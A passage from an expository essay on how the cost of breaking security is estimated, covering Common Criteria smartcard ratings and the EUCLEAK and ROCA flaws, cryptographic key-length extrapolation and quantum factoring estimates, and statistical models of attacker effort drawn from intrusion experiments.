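To compute k⁻¹, the chip runs the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. Infineon's designers multiplied k by a random mask first, so that the timing would reveal only the masked number. But the mask was 32 bits long, short enough for Roche to recover it. He timed the divisions with an electromagnetic probe placed over the chip, reconstructed the masked number and then worked out the key.

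The owner of a YubiKey cannot choose or see its private key, which makes it hard to practise on. Roche therefore developed the attack on the Feitian A22, a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, on which he could load his own keys. The card served the same purpose as the open samples that developers give to laboratories, except that anybody could buy an A22.

Roche's equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. He also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs the device for a few minutes, plus the time to open its case. Roche's offline computation took about 24 hours, and he thought better engineering could cut this to under an hour. For most accounts, the attacker would also have to steal the password. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, since phishing is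 the greater danger.

He estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 for the security chips in computers and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. His chart of chip families adds up to 77 certificates and 27 maintenance updates. The YubiKey's chip and library alone went through five certifications between 2014 and 2022.

The attack's details are enough to score it roughly on ENISA's 2025 smartcard table. The lower estimate below assumes the cheap oscilloscope, the faster computation and a proficient operator for the second phase. The higher one assumes more expensive equipment, a slower computation, a team of experts for the first phase and an expert for the second.

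| Factor | Lower estimate (identification / exploitation) | Higher estimate (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 6 / 3 | 6 / 4 |
| Expertise | 5 / 2 | 7 / 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Equipment | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 + 7 = 19 | 16 + 12 = 28 |

The estimates are nine points apart, enough to separate AVA_VAN.2 from AVA_VAN.4. Both are below the 31 points required for AVA_VAN.5, so the chips would have lost their rating under any reasonable scoring of this attack.

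### Published vulnerabilities across all certificates

Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They wrote software to match the certified products against the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. They found at least one listed vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5 per cent) and 274 of the archived ones (7 per cent).

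These shares are probably too low, because the software matched only 684 certificates to a product in the database. Of those, 362, or 53 per cent, had a vulnerability. But that share is probably too high, since products often enter the database because somebody has found a flaw in them. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89 per cent were correct.

Fifty-nine per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41 per cent were already public by then, but the evaluated version may have included a patch. The certification documents don't record whether it did.

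The study also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder vulnerabilities during the life of their certificates. They tended to have milder vulnerabilities but hardly fewer. The study measured this with rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero if two quantities are unrelated. The overall assurance level (EAL) had a correlation of −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.28 with their average severity. For AVA_VAN, the correlations were −0.08 and −0.34.

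That would make sense if evaluators tend to find the worst flaws and leave many lesser ones. But it could also be because the products that seek high levels may be smaller and simpler, or because of how many outsiders examine them. The study does not separate these explanations.

It also leaves smartcards out of these statistics, because the smartcard industry seldom reports flaws through the database. The software found only two distinct vulnerabilities among smartcards: ROCA, in 16 certificates, and a flaw in an NXP chip, in 7. Smartcards have the most elaborate effort ratings, but the best evidence about them is still a handful of cases.

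Another difficulty is that a published flaw may lie outside the target of evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. A flaw in its network interface would not contradict the certificate's claims, though it might well surprise the buyer.

### Wrong scores and missed attacks

A rating can be too high because the evaluators overestimated the difficulty of the successful attack or never thought of it. The rating is the lowest score among the attacks they considered, and an attack they missed may score lower. So even if every score is right, the rating is only an upper limit on the product's resistance at the time of the evaluation, because people keep inventing new techniques.

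A better scoring table, or a more careful judgement of expertise and time, can correct a wrong score. Neither helps with a missed attack, because someone has to think of an attack before it can be scored.

The evaluators may have missed the attack on the terminals or overestimated its cost. Drimer and colleagues mention both among the ways an evaluation can fail, but nobody outside can say which happened without the secret report. The evaluators could have known of the weakness, given the 2005 survey. Drimer and colleagues also suspect that Visa's requirement was impossible to meet. They describe a thin circuit that a thief could slip into the card slot and that no cheap terminal seemed able to detect, although they had not built the circuit. If they are right, the laboratories were under pressure to pass products against a standard that no product could meet.

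ROCA looks like a missed attack, since the factoring method was new. EUCLEAK is harder to classify. Timing leaks are a well-known danger, and Roche noticed early on that the inversion did not take constant time, which surprised him in such a sensitive operation. But as far as he knew, nobody had shown that this algorithm was vulnerable to such measurements, and he quotes a 2020 paper that considered it safe in one setting. Infineon's evaluators may have decided that the 32-bit mask was enough, or they may not have examined the inversion, but outsiders can't tell because the laboratories keep their methods and results confidential.

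Neither explanation covers a flaw that arises when one certified product uses another. Atmel's certified cryptographic toolbox had both secure and fast functions, and its security target stated that the fast ones had no protection against power analysis. The maker of the Athena IDProtect card, which had its own certificate, probably used the fast functions by mistake, and researchers extracted the card's keys by timing its signatures. The toolbox's certificate described the functions accurately, but the card used them incorrectly.

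EUCLEAK went undetected in 77 evaluations. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, all of them would have missed it only about 2 per cent of the time. Either the chance was much lower, or the evaluations were not independent. I suspect that many were not, because successive evaluations of the same chip and library tend to build on earlier results and would repeat what those missed.

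Roche's timeline also shows how much the time available for the search matters. He reverse-engineered part of the library in early 2022, tried an unsuccessful attack in spring 2023, and gave up that summer. He succeeded only after reopening the project in 2024. A laboratory with three person-months could reasonably have stopped after the failed attack, but it would have had the source code, which Roche had to reconstruct from measurements.

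### What the schemes do about it

Certification schemes have several ways to keep ratings current. Smartcard laboratories and certification bodies share and update a list of attack methods. A laboratory can reassess an unchanged product against newer attacks. If the product changes slightly, the maker can request a maintenance update instead of a full evaluation. Under EUCC's patch rules, a laboratory can examine the maker's patching process so that an urgent fix need not wait for a complete new evaluation.

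The shared list should prevent failures like that of the terminals, where the weakness was already known. It could not have included ROCA or EUCLEAK before somebody found them, but once they were public, laboratories could check other makers' chips for the same weaknesses, which may be the list's greatest value.

Reassessment and maintenance depend on what the evaluators know at the time. The 27 maintenance updates of Infineon's chips did not reveal the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products that had acquired a known vulnerability since certification. In one, the maker had only revised the guidance so that a vulnerable feature, off by default, would stay off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several dismissed the vulnerabilities as outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons only in a confidential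 report. They recommend publishing these reports and giving certificates consistent identifiers so that users can trace which products contain a flawed component, which would have helped Estonia.

Patch rules help only if the product can accept a patch. Roche notes that the library on most security chips cannot be upgraded once the chips are in use. Infineon had a working fix, a longer mask, by July 2024, but as far as he knew the fix had not yet passed certification when he published in September. Owners of older YubiKeys cannot update them and would have to replace them.

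The schemes' measures therefore deal fairly well with attacks that have already been described, but poorly with new ones. Drimer and colleagues argued that laboratories compete to be lenient because manufacturers choose and pay them, and that certification bodies appeared never to have withdrawn a laboratory's licence. To get more people looking for vulnerabilities, they proposed a mandatory reward for each one that an outsider finds in a certified product, set at $10,000 for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. The certification bodies would pay the rewards, so they would lose money when a laboratory was careless.

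## Computing the cost of breaking a cipher

Nemec and colleagues estimated that one processor core could break a flawed 2048-bit Infineon key in under 100 years. The severity of the flaw depends on how long a sound key of the same length should last. Cryptographers can calculate this because the best published attack on a cipher is known in full. They can count its steps, so they don't have to award points for expertise or equipment.

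### Bits of security

Anyone who has an encrypted message but not the key can try every possible key. A key of s bits has 2ˢ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Cryptographers use the same scale for other kinds of attack, and say a system has s bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2ˢ operations. The draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) refers to operations "of some kind", which leaves open what counts as one operation.

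A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one.

The trillion is an arbitrary figure. A better benchmark is the largest guessing machine people have built, which is probably the Bitcoin network. Its miners earn money by repeatedly computing a hash function (a function that reduces any input to a short digest) until a result meets a target. In 2025 the network reached roughly 10²¹ hashes a second. If every hash were a guess at a 128-bit key, the network would need about 11 billion years to try all the keys, and would have about one chance in 11 billion of finding the right one in the first year. At the same rate it would exhaust 112-bit keys in about 165,000 years, 80-bit keys in 20 minutes and 56-bit keys in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

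Mining chips can't test cipher keys, so an attacker would have to design and buy different ones. But the comparison shows roughly how much hardware people will buy when it is profitable, and 128 bits leaves a wide margin even against that much hardware.

### Why factoring is different

An attacker on RSA factors the public number N, the product of two secret primes, instead of trying keys. Some factoring methods are much faster than trial division, which would take longer than the age of the universe for any key in use. An RSA key therefore has to be far longer than 128 bits to offer 128 bits of security.

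The number field sieve, the fastest published method for factoring a large number N, looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 91, for example, 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3². The difference 10 − 3 = 7 shares a factor with 91, which is 7 × 13. For large N, nobody can find such a pair directly, so the sieve collects billions of "relations", which come from numbers that split entirely into small primes. A very large linear algebra calculation then picks out a set of relations that multiply together to give squares.

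Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, give its running time as

L(N) = exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) × (1 + o(1))].

The term o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Nobody knows its exact size for the key lengths in use, and Boudot and colleagues warn that it makes the formula quite inaccurate as an absolute count of operations. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) give the example of a 512-bit number that researchers factored in 1999. The formula without the correction gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, but the computation took fewer than 3 × 10¹⁷. The formula is more useful for ratios. If factoring one number took time t, factoring a somewhat larger one should take about t times the ratio of their L values.

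The measured times come from record factorizations of numbers in the RSA Factoring Challenge. A team factored the 768-bit RSA-768 in 2009. Boudot and colleagues' comparison with another record implies that this took about 1,500 core-years on the processors of the time, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. They factored RSA-240, which has 240 decimal digits (795 bits), in about 950 core-years, and the 829-bit RSA-250 in about 2,700. For RSA-250, collecting the relations took 2,450 core-years and the linear algebra, on a matrix with 405 million rows, took 250.

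RSA-250 is the larger number, but factoring it took less than twice as much computing as factoring RSA-768, while the formula predicts six times as much. The difference reflects newer processors, better software and a more careful choice of parameters. The same team factored RSA-240 and RSA-250 with the same software and measured the computing on the same type of processor. For these two numbers, the formula predicts a ratio of 2.7 and the measured ratio is 2.8.

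The same method gives an estimate for 2048 bits:

1. The natural logarithm of a 2048-bit number is 2048 × 0.6931 ≈ 1,420, and its cube root is 11.24.
2. The logarithm of 1,420 is 7.26, which becomes 3.75 when raised to the power 2/3.
3. Multiplying 1.923 (the cube root of 64/9) by 11.24 and 3.75 gives an exponent of about 81.0.
4. The same steps for RSA-250 give 54.8. The difference is 26.2, and e^26.2 is about 2.4 × 10¹¹.
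5. Multiplying the 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 by this ratio gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ core-years.

| Length of N | Exponent | Work relative to RSA-250 | Core-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits (RSA-250) | 54.8 | 1 | 2,700 (measured) |
| 1024 bits | 60.1 | 200 | 550,000 |
| 2048 bits | 81.0 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3072 bits | 96.2 | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

A million cores would need about 600 million years to break a 2048-bit key. They would need about seven months for a 1024-bit key, provided the linear algebra could also be done, which is harder to split among machines. The flawed Infineon keys could be broken in under 100 core-years, which made them several trillion times easier to break than sound 2048-bit keys.

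The figure for 2048 bits is much less certain than the one for 1024 bits. Lenstra and Verheul recommend extrapolating only over a limited range, because the correction term changes for much larger numbers and extrapolation then overestimates the work. Breaking RSA-2048 with this factoring method may therefore take far fewer than 6 × 10¹⁴ core-years.

### From work to key lengths and dates

Six hundred trillion years of factoring RSA-2048 on the 2.1 GHz cores that Boudot and colleagues used is about 2¹⁰⁵ clock cycles. NIST rates RSA-2048 at 112 bits, but the two figures measure different things. Trying a key takes more than one clock cycle, so counting in key trials would make RSA look weaker still. However, the number field sieve also needs a great deal of memory, which a search through keys does not. NIST's figures are also rounded to a few standard levels. The formula makes a 3072-bit key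 about 2²² times harder to factor than a 2048-bit one, but NIST's table puts them only 16 bits apart.

| Classical security | Symmetric cipher | RSA modulus | Elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits or less | two-key Triple DES | 1024 | 160–223 |
| 112 bits | three-key Triple DES | 2048 | 224–255 |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3072 | 256–383 |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7680 | 384–511 |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15360 | 512 or more |

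Elliptic-curve systems need keys about twice as long as a symmetric cipher's for the same security, because the best known general attack takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys in steps. Boudot and colleagues point out that RSA key lengths grow much faster, roughly with the cube of the security level.

A key length also needs a date, because computers get faster. Lenstra and Verheul start from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys that the United States adopted in 1977, and assume that it was good enough for commercial use until 1982. They then assume that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The necessary length of a symmetric key in year y is then

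56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits,

or about three extra bits every four years. The rule gives 90 bits for 2026 and 93 for 2030, and a 128-bit key would last until about 2075.

For RSA, "Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes" also assumes that better algorithms will keep halving the cost of factoring every 18 months, as they had over the previous 25 years. On these assumptions, a 2048-bit key was adequate only until 2022. NIST still lists that key size as acceptable, so its guidance differs from the paper's estimate by several years.

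Records since 1999 suggest that Lenstra and Verheul were too cautious in assuming that better algorithms would halve the work of an attack every 18 months. That rate would have reduced the work by a factor of about 16,000 by 2020. The 512-bit factorisation in 1999 took at most 20 years of computing on a 450 MHz PC. Scaling this up to RSA-250 with the formula, and allowing for clock speed, gives about 160,000 core-years, some 60 times what Boudot and colleagues needed. Part of that factor of 60 comes from processors that do more in each clock cycle.

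Lenstra and Verheul would probably not accept this as a criticism, because they think unpublished attacks are years ahead of published ones. In a story they tell, Michael Wiener presented a design for a million-dollar DES-cracking machine in 1993, and someone praised his work and offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85 per cent of the cost.

Ciphers with the same number of bits of security can also cost different amounts of money to break. Special-purpose hardware makes trying keys much cheaper, but Lenstra and Verheul thought it unlikely to help much with factoring. They estimated that a unit of computing could cost up to 2,600 times as much on ordinary PCs as on dedicated chips. For 2020 they recommended 1,881-bit RSA keys to match a symmetric cipher in the computation needed to break it, but only 1,472-bit keys to match it in the cost of the attacker's equipment. They had little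 confidence in the second figure, because it depends on the price of a PC and on nobody building a good factoring machine.

### DES, SHA-1 and SIKE

A DES-cracking machine built in 1998, often remembered as the end of DES, cost $130,000 and took 112 hours to find a key. Estimates for such machines had been public for two decades. In 1977 critics proposed a $20 million machine that would find a key in 12 hours, and a 1980 correction raised the estimate to $50 million and two days. Lenstra and Verheul check their rule for the growth of computing power against this history. Applied to the 1980 estimate, the rule implies that a million-dollar machine in 1993 would find a key in six hours, compared with three and a half hours for Wiener's design.

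For 1998 the rule gives 4.6 hours on a $130,000 machine, so the machine actually built was 24 times slower. The cited explanation is that the project was small, and at that scale every doubling of the budget would have quadrupled the speed. The method had predicted the cost of breaking DES reasonably well, but organisations went on using DES, presumably because they did not expect anyone to spend the money to attack them.

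SHA-1, a hash function with a 160-bit digest, failed for a different reason. Its users relied on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same digest, called a collision. Because of the birthday paradox, a generic search finds one after about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Under Lenstra and Verheul's rule, 80 bits would have been enough until 2013. But in 2005 cryptanalysts published an attack that exploits the internal structure of SHA-1, and in 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced a collision with about 2⁶³ computations. That is about 130,000 times less work than the generic search, and none of the saving comes from faster hardware. Cheaper graphics processors and further improvements to the attack then brought the price of a collision within an academic group's budget.

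Lenstra and Verheul had left this possibility out on purpose. They assumed that people would stop using any cipher or hash function as soon as somebody found an attack faster than the generic one. In practice, replacing SHA-1 took many years.

Users had years of warning in those two cases but almost none with SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven broke it within 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*. On a single core, 62 minutes is about 2⁴³ clock cycles, and the version they broke was supposed to be as hard to break as a 128-bit key. The attack used extra information in SIKE's public messages, which made the expected search unnecessary.

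The calculations of the work that the earlier attacks needed were correct. Lenstra and Verheul had warned in general terms that "a single bright idea" could destroy the security of a cryptosystem, as had happened to the knapsack systems of the 1980s and to one special class of elliptic curves.

### A quantum computer for RSA-2048

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer. Quantum bits, or qubits, are error-prone, so each reliable "logical" qubit must be made from many physical ones. People who estimate the resources needed for the attack therefore count physical qubits, along with hours and Toffoli gates, a kind of logic operation that accounts for most of the computation.

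Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. They assumed a flat grid on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours and one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, assumed a similar machine and reduced the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of about five days. The reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. The new design needs 1,399 logical qubits instead of about 6,200, although it uses more than twice as many Toffoli gates.

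In February, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowered the figure to under 100,000 physical qubits running for about a month, or 400,000 running for a day. This estimate depends on hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that each qubit would need links to ten others, including links that can't lie flat on a chip, and that nobody has simulated the error-correcting codes extensively. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated about 23,000 cat qubits running for 3.14 days, assuming that these qubits never have one of the two main types of error.

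| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid |
| Gidney | under 1 million | about 5 days | flat grid |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | under 100,000 | about a month | ten links per qubit |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | about 23,000 | 3.14 days | "cat" qubits with only one type of error |

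Only the first two rows assume comparable hardware, so the fair measure of progress is a factor of twenty in six years. The later rows show how far the figure can fall if engineers can build better machines. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) mentions a Caltech proposal to run Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 single-atom qubits.

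*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) reported circuits designed by an automated search driven by a language model. They need fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2019 design and 6.5 billion in the 2025 one.

Quantum computers would break elliptic curves sooner. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* estimates that fewer than half a million physical qubits on a flat grid could break a 256-bit curve, which NIST's table lists at 128-bit security. The attack would take minutes, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). The researchers kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check that the circuits have the claimed size without seeing them. Within about three months, others published an open design that needs similar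 resources, so the secrecy caused little delay.

Longer RSA keys add little protection against a quantum computer. Moving from 2048 to 3072 bits makes the number field sieve millions of times slower, but in Gidney's design it only triples the number of Toffoli gates and raises the number of logical qubits from 1,399 to 2,043. Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable because the known quantum attack on them gives a far smaller speed-up. For this reason NIST now grades its post-quantum algorithms by comparison with attacks on AES and on hash functions, and in its draft it questions whether a single number of bits can describe different types of algorithm.

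### Deadlines for a machine that does not exist

Current quantum computers have a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits, and nobody knows when one large enough to break RSA will exist. Governments have still set deadlines for replacing RSA, partly because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine is available.

According to slides by Regenscheid (2026), the NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) would deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, while symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security would stay approved. An executive order of 22 June 2026 set earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. Agencies must switch those systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end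 of 2031 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*). The order probably puts key establishment first because messages recorded now could be decrypted later, whereas signatures can't be forged with a quantum computer until one exists.

The remaining federal systems have until 2035 to migrate to post-quantum cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. Under the European Union's roadmap, critical infrastructure should finish migrating by 2030. In October 2026, NIST added guidance on which systems to move first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

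Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop in *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that 2031 was far too late because adversaries are already collecting traffic. Whether she is right depends on how long the information must stay secret and when a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives. Estimates of the qubits needed help with neither question, except by showing that the computer may not have to be as large as people thought in 2019.

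### When extrapolation is sound

Extrapolating an attack's cost is reasonable if somebody has run the same attack at a nearby size and its cost grows in a known way. Key search meets both conditions almost perfectly, since every key takes the same time to try. Classical factoring meets them over a range of a few hundred bits. Nobody has run Shor's algorithm at a scale comparable to the factoring of RSA-250, so there is no full-scale run to extrapolate from, and the estimates rest on models of hardware that nobody has built.

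The work must also be divisible among machines, or a larger budget will not shorten the attack. Trying keys can be divided perfectly, and so can collecting relations in the number field sieve. The sieve's linear algebra is harder to divide, and in 2001 Lenstra and Verheul reported that many considered it the main obstacle to larger factorisations. They chose not to rely on that obstacle, and Boudot and colleagues' results support their choice. With well-chosen parameters, the linear algebra took less than a tenth of the computing time in both of their factorisations.

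Two systems with the same number of bits of security can differ a good deal in how likely they are to be broken by an attacker who can do only part of the work. Searching a tenth of the keys of a symmetric cipher gives a 10 per cent chance of success. Doing a tenth of the work of an attack on an elliptic curve gives only about a 1 per cent chance, and doing a tenth of the number field sieve gives none, because the sieve produces no factors until it finishes.

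The calculation also covers only the mathematical problem. Lenstra and Verheul observed that nearly all the failures they had seen came from bad protocols or passwords, and the Infineon chips in the previous section failed through weak key generation and a timing leak. The calculation has a further gap for RSA, because nobody has proved that an attacker has to factor N to break it.

Experiments at larger sizes can't check the assumption that no better attack exists. A record factorisation shows only how well the known method works. Mathematicians have proved that the best known attack on elliptic curves is essentially optimal, but only among attacks that don't use the curve's particular structure. Lenstra and Verheul say they know of no practical situation in which attackers are limited in this way.

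Cryptographers rely on the record of failed attempts to break a cipher, and how much confidence that record justifies depends on who tried and for how long. Lenstra and Verheul list more than a dozen improvements to factoring between the early 1970s and 2000. Each one made keys somewhat weaker, and users could respond by choosing longer ones. This is a fairly good reason to expect RSA to keep weakening gradually against ordinary computers. SIKE had a much shorter history, and its designers' estimate of 128 bits of security was based only on the attacks known by 2022.

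## Treating attack effort like operating time

Nobody can count the steps needed to break into an office network, as cryptographers do for a cipher, because the attacker may use an undiscovered flaw. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring the security of such systems statistically. Just as reliability engineers estimate a failure rate from past failures, security engineers could record how much effort attackers spend before each breach to estimate how well the system resists attack.

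Littlewood and colleagues were dissatisfied with the evaluation levels of the time, such as those in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, an early counterpart of Common Criteria. The levels described how developers designed and built a system. A system with a higher level might well have fewer breaches, but nobody could infer from the level how many to expect.

### From hours to effort

Operating time is a poor measure of exposure to attack, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. An attacker can also prepare on a different machine, which adds nothing to the target's operating time, or bribe an administrator, which takes almost no time and works better with a larger bribe. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort, a quantity meant to combine the attacker's time, money, experience and ability.

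Let E be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach. The security function is the probability that the system survives an effort of e:

R(e) = P(E > e).

If f(e) is the probability density of E, the hazard rate is h(e) = f(e)/R(e), the rate of breaches per unit of effort once attackers have spent e without success. The mean effort to breach is the area under the curve R(e).

| Reliability | Security |
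|---|---|
| time to next failure | effort to next breach |
| failures per hour | breaches per unit of effort |
| mean time to failure | mean effort to breach |
| chance of completing a mission without failure | chance of resisting an attack of a given effort |

In the simplest case, the hazard rate λ is constant. Effort then follows an exponential distribution, with R(e) = exp(−λe) and mean 1/λ, and an attacker who has failed for a week is no nearer to success than when she began. In software reliability, a constant rate is often a fair approximation, because a program receives a long stream of inputs, each with a small chance of triggering a fault, and the mix of inputs changes little from day to day.

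An owner usually wants to know how many breaches to expect per year, which depends on both the breach rate per hour of attack and the hours attackers spend each year. If a system suffers one breach per 500 hours of attack and attackers spend 1,000 hours a year on it, the owner should expect about two breaches a year. Littlewood and colleagues concentrated on the breach rate per unit of effort, which is closer to a property of the system, and left aside the yearly effort because it depends on who wants to attack.

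### Whose effort, for what reward, and who is watching

A constant rate requires attacks to stay much the same over time, but attackers have good reason to vary them. A sensible attacker tries her most promising idea first, so her chance of success per hour should fall as she moves on to less promising ones. She also learns from her failures, which should raise that chance. Littlewood and colleagues thought these effects might roughly cancel out, but had no data. They also allowed that R(e) might never reach zero, since an attacker may believe that no amount of effort would get her in.

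If many people each make a small attempt, one after another, the owner may reasonably treat their combined effort as a stream with a constant rate, even if each attacker's own chances are changing. But he doesn't see every breach, so his estimate of R(e) can differ from the attacker's. Littlewood and colleagues imagined a third observer, "God", who sees all the breaches, including those that both the owner and the attacker missed. If a test showed the owner that he had been more optimistic than this observer, he could correct his view of the system in use.

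Breaches also differ in value. An attacker decides how much effort to spend based on the reward she expects, and her gain need not equal the owner's loss. She may even gain something before any breach. If she has tried some of a system's possible passwords without success, she could sell the list of failures to another attacker, who would then have fewer left to try. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that a full model should describe how reward accumulates with effort, but admitted that even counting breaches raised questions they couldn't answer. They proposed having "tame" attackers attack a real system and recording what happened.

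### Students attack a university network

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot of this experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The attackers were final-year master's students in computer engineering who worked with computers in their spare time. They attacked a network in everyday use, made up of 22 Sun workstations that shared one file server. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The experimenters planted no flaws, forbade collaboration and asked for a report on every attack and every breach. In seven weeks, the thirteen students filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

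About two thirds of the methods were standard. Nine students restarted a workstation in single-user mode, which gives whoever is at the keyboard full control of that machine. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to take over the server and with it the whole system. Six ran password-guessing programs, and four found passwords. One student monitored other people's keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including the system owner's.

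The owner hardly noticed the attacks. The only step he definitely took in response was to change back an administrator's password that one of the attackers had changed. If he had estimated the breach rate from what he saw, he would have had almost no breaches to count.

Measuring the students' effort proved harder than getting them to break in. Many left out the time they spent thinking and planning, and some worked on several attacks at once. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations, which could count as 24 hours, as 528 machine-hours or as the few minutes a student took to start it. A Trojan horse (a malicious program disguised as a harmless one) may sit for days before somebody runs it. Even for the single-user restart, one student took much longer than most of the others because he had to look up the procedure in manuals. Olovsson and colleagues could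 not find a way to combine all this into one number. Common Criteria evaluators face the same difficulty and resolve it by convention, using a table of points.

The students also disagreed about what to report as a breach, and one wrote that only full administrator access counted. Some stopped taking part once they had that access, disappointed that it had been so easy. The data are therefore of little use for estimating how long those students would have needed to find anything harder.

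### Three phases and a mean of four hours

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers find out about the system and rarely break in. In the standard phase, they try known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so their chance of success is small again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), reports that the attackers were undergraduates and the target was a distributed computer system.

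Breaches in the standard phase appeared to be statistically equivalent, and the times between them followed an exponential distribution. The mean time between breaches was four hours, according to a *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, where Olovsson presented an earlier version of the work. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional methods of reliability modelling might apply to security.

Their result supports the constant rate only for the middle of an attack, and the owner of a well-defended system cares more about the end. If the mean time to a breach stays at four hours, the chance that a system survives 24 hours of work is exp(−6), or about 0.25 per cent. If the attacker instead runs out of standard methods after eight hours and the breach rate then drops to a tenth, the chance is exp(−2) × exp(−0.4), or about 9 per cent, some 37 times higher. The two models agree for the first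 eight hours, so an experiment that stops there can't distinguish them. If a system has already closed off every standard method, its attackers start in the innovative phase, where breaches are too rare to supply much data. Littlewood and colleagues had expected this difficulty and recommended starting with systems of modest security.

### Intrusions in the field

In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, Holm (2014) tested the exponential assumption on intrusions detected across a very large number of computers over several years. An exponential distribution fitted the times between intrusions less well than a log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long gaps. Successive intrusions on the same computer also tended to come closer together. This is the stronger evidence about real attacks, because nobody chose the attackers or told them the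 rules. But Holm had to measure calendar time, since nobody knows how much work the intruders did, and he could count only detected intrusions. His result is evidence against a constant rate of breaches over calendar time, but it doesn't show whether the rate would be constant per unit of effort.

Other researchers have since calculated time to compromise without observing attacks. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) estimated the expected time from the known vulnerabilities visible to an attacker and the attacker's skill level. They applied the model to an industrial control system before and after security improvements. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated it for control systems in general in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. Later work that Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt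 (2023) describe combined the values for individual vulnerabilities into a mean for a whole system. Such models can help an owner decide which weakness to fix first, but they are calculated from assumptions about attackers and don't test whether break-ins follow the assumed pattern.

### Different attackers, shared flaws and unbroken systems

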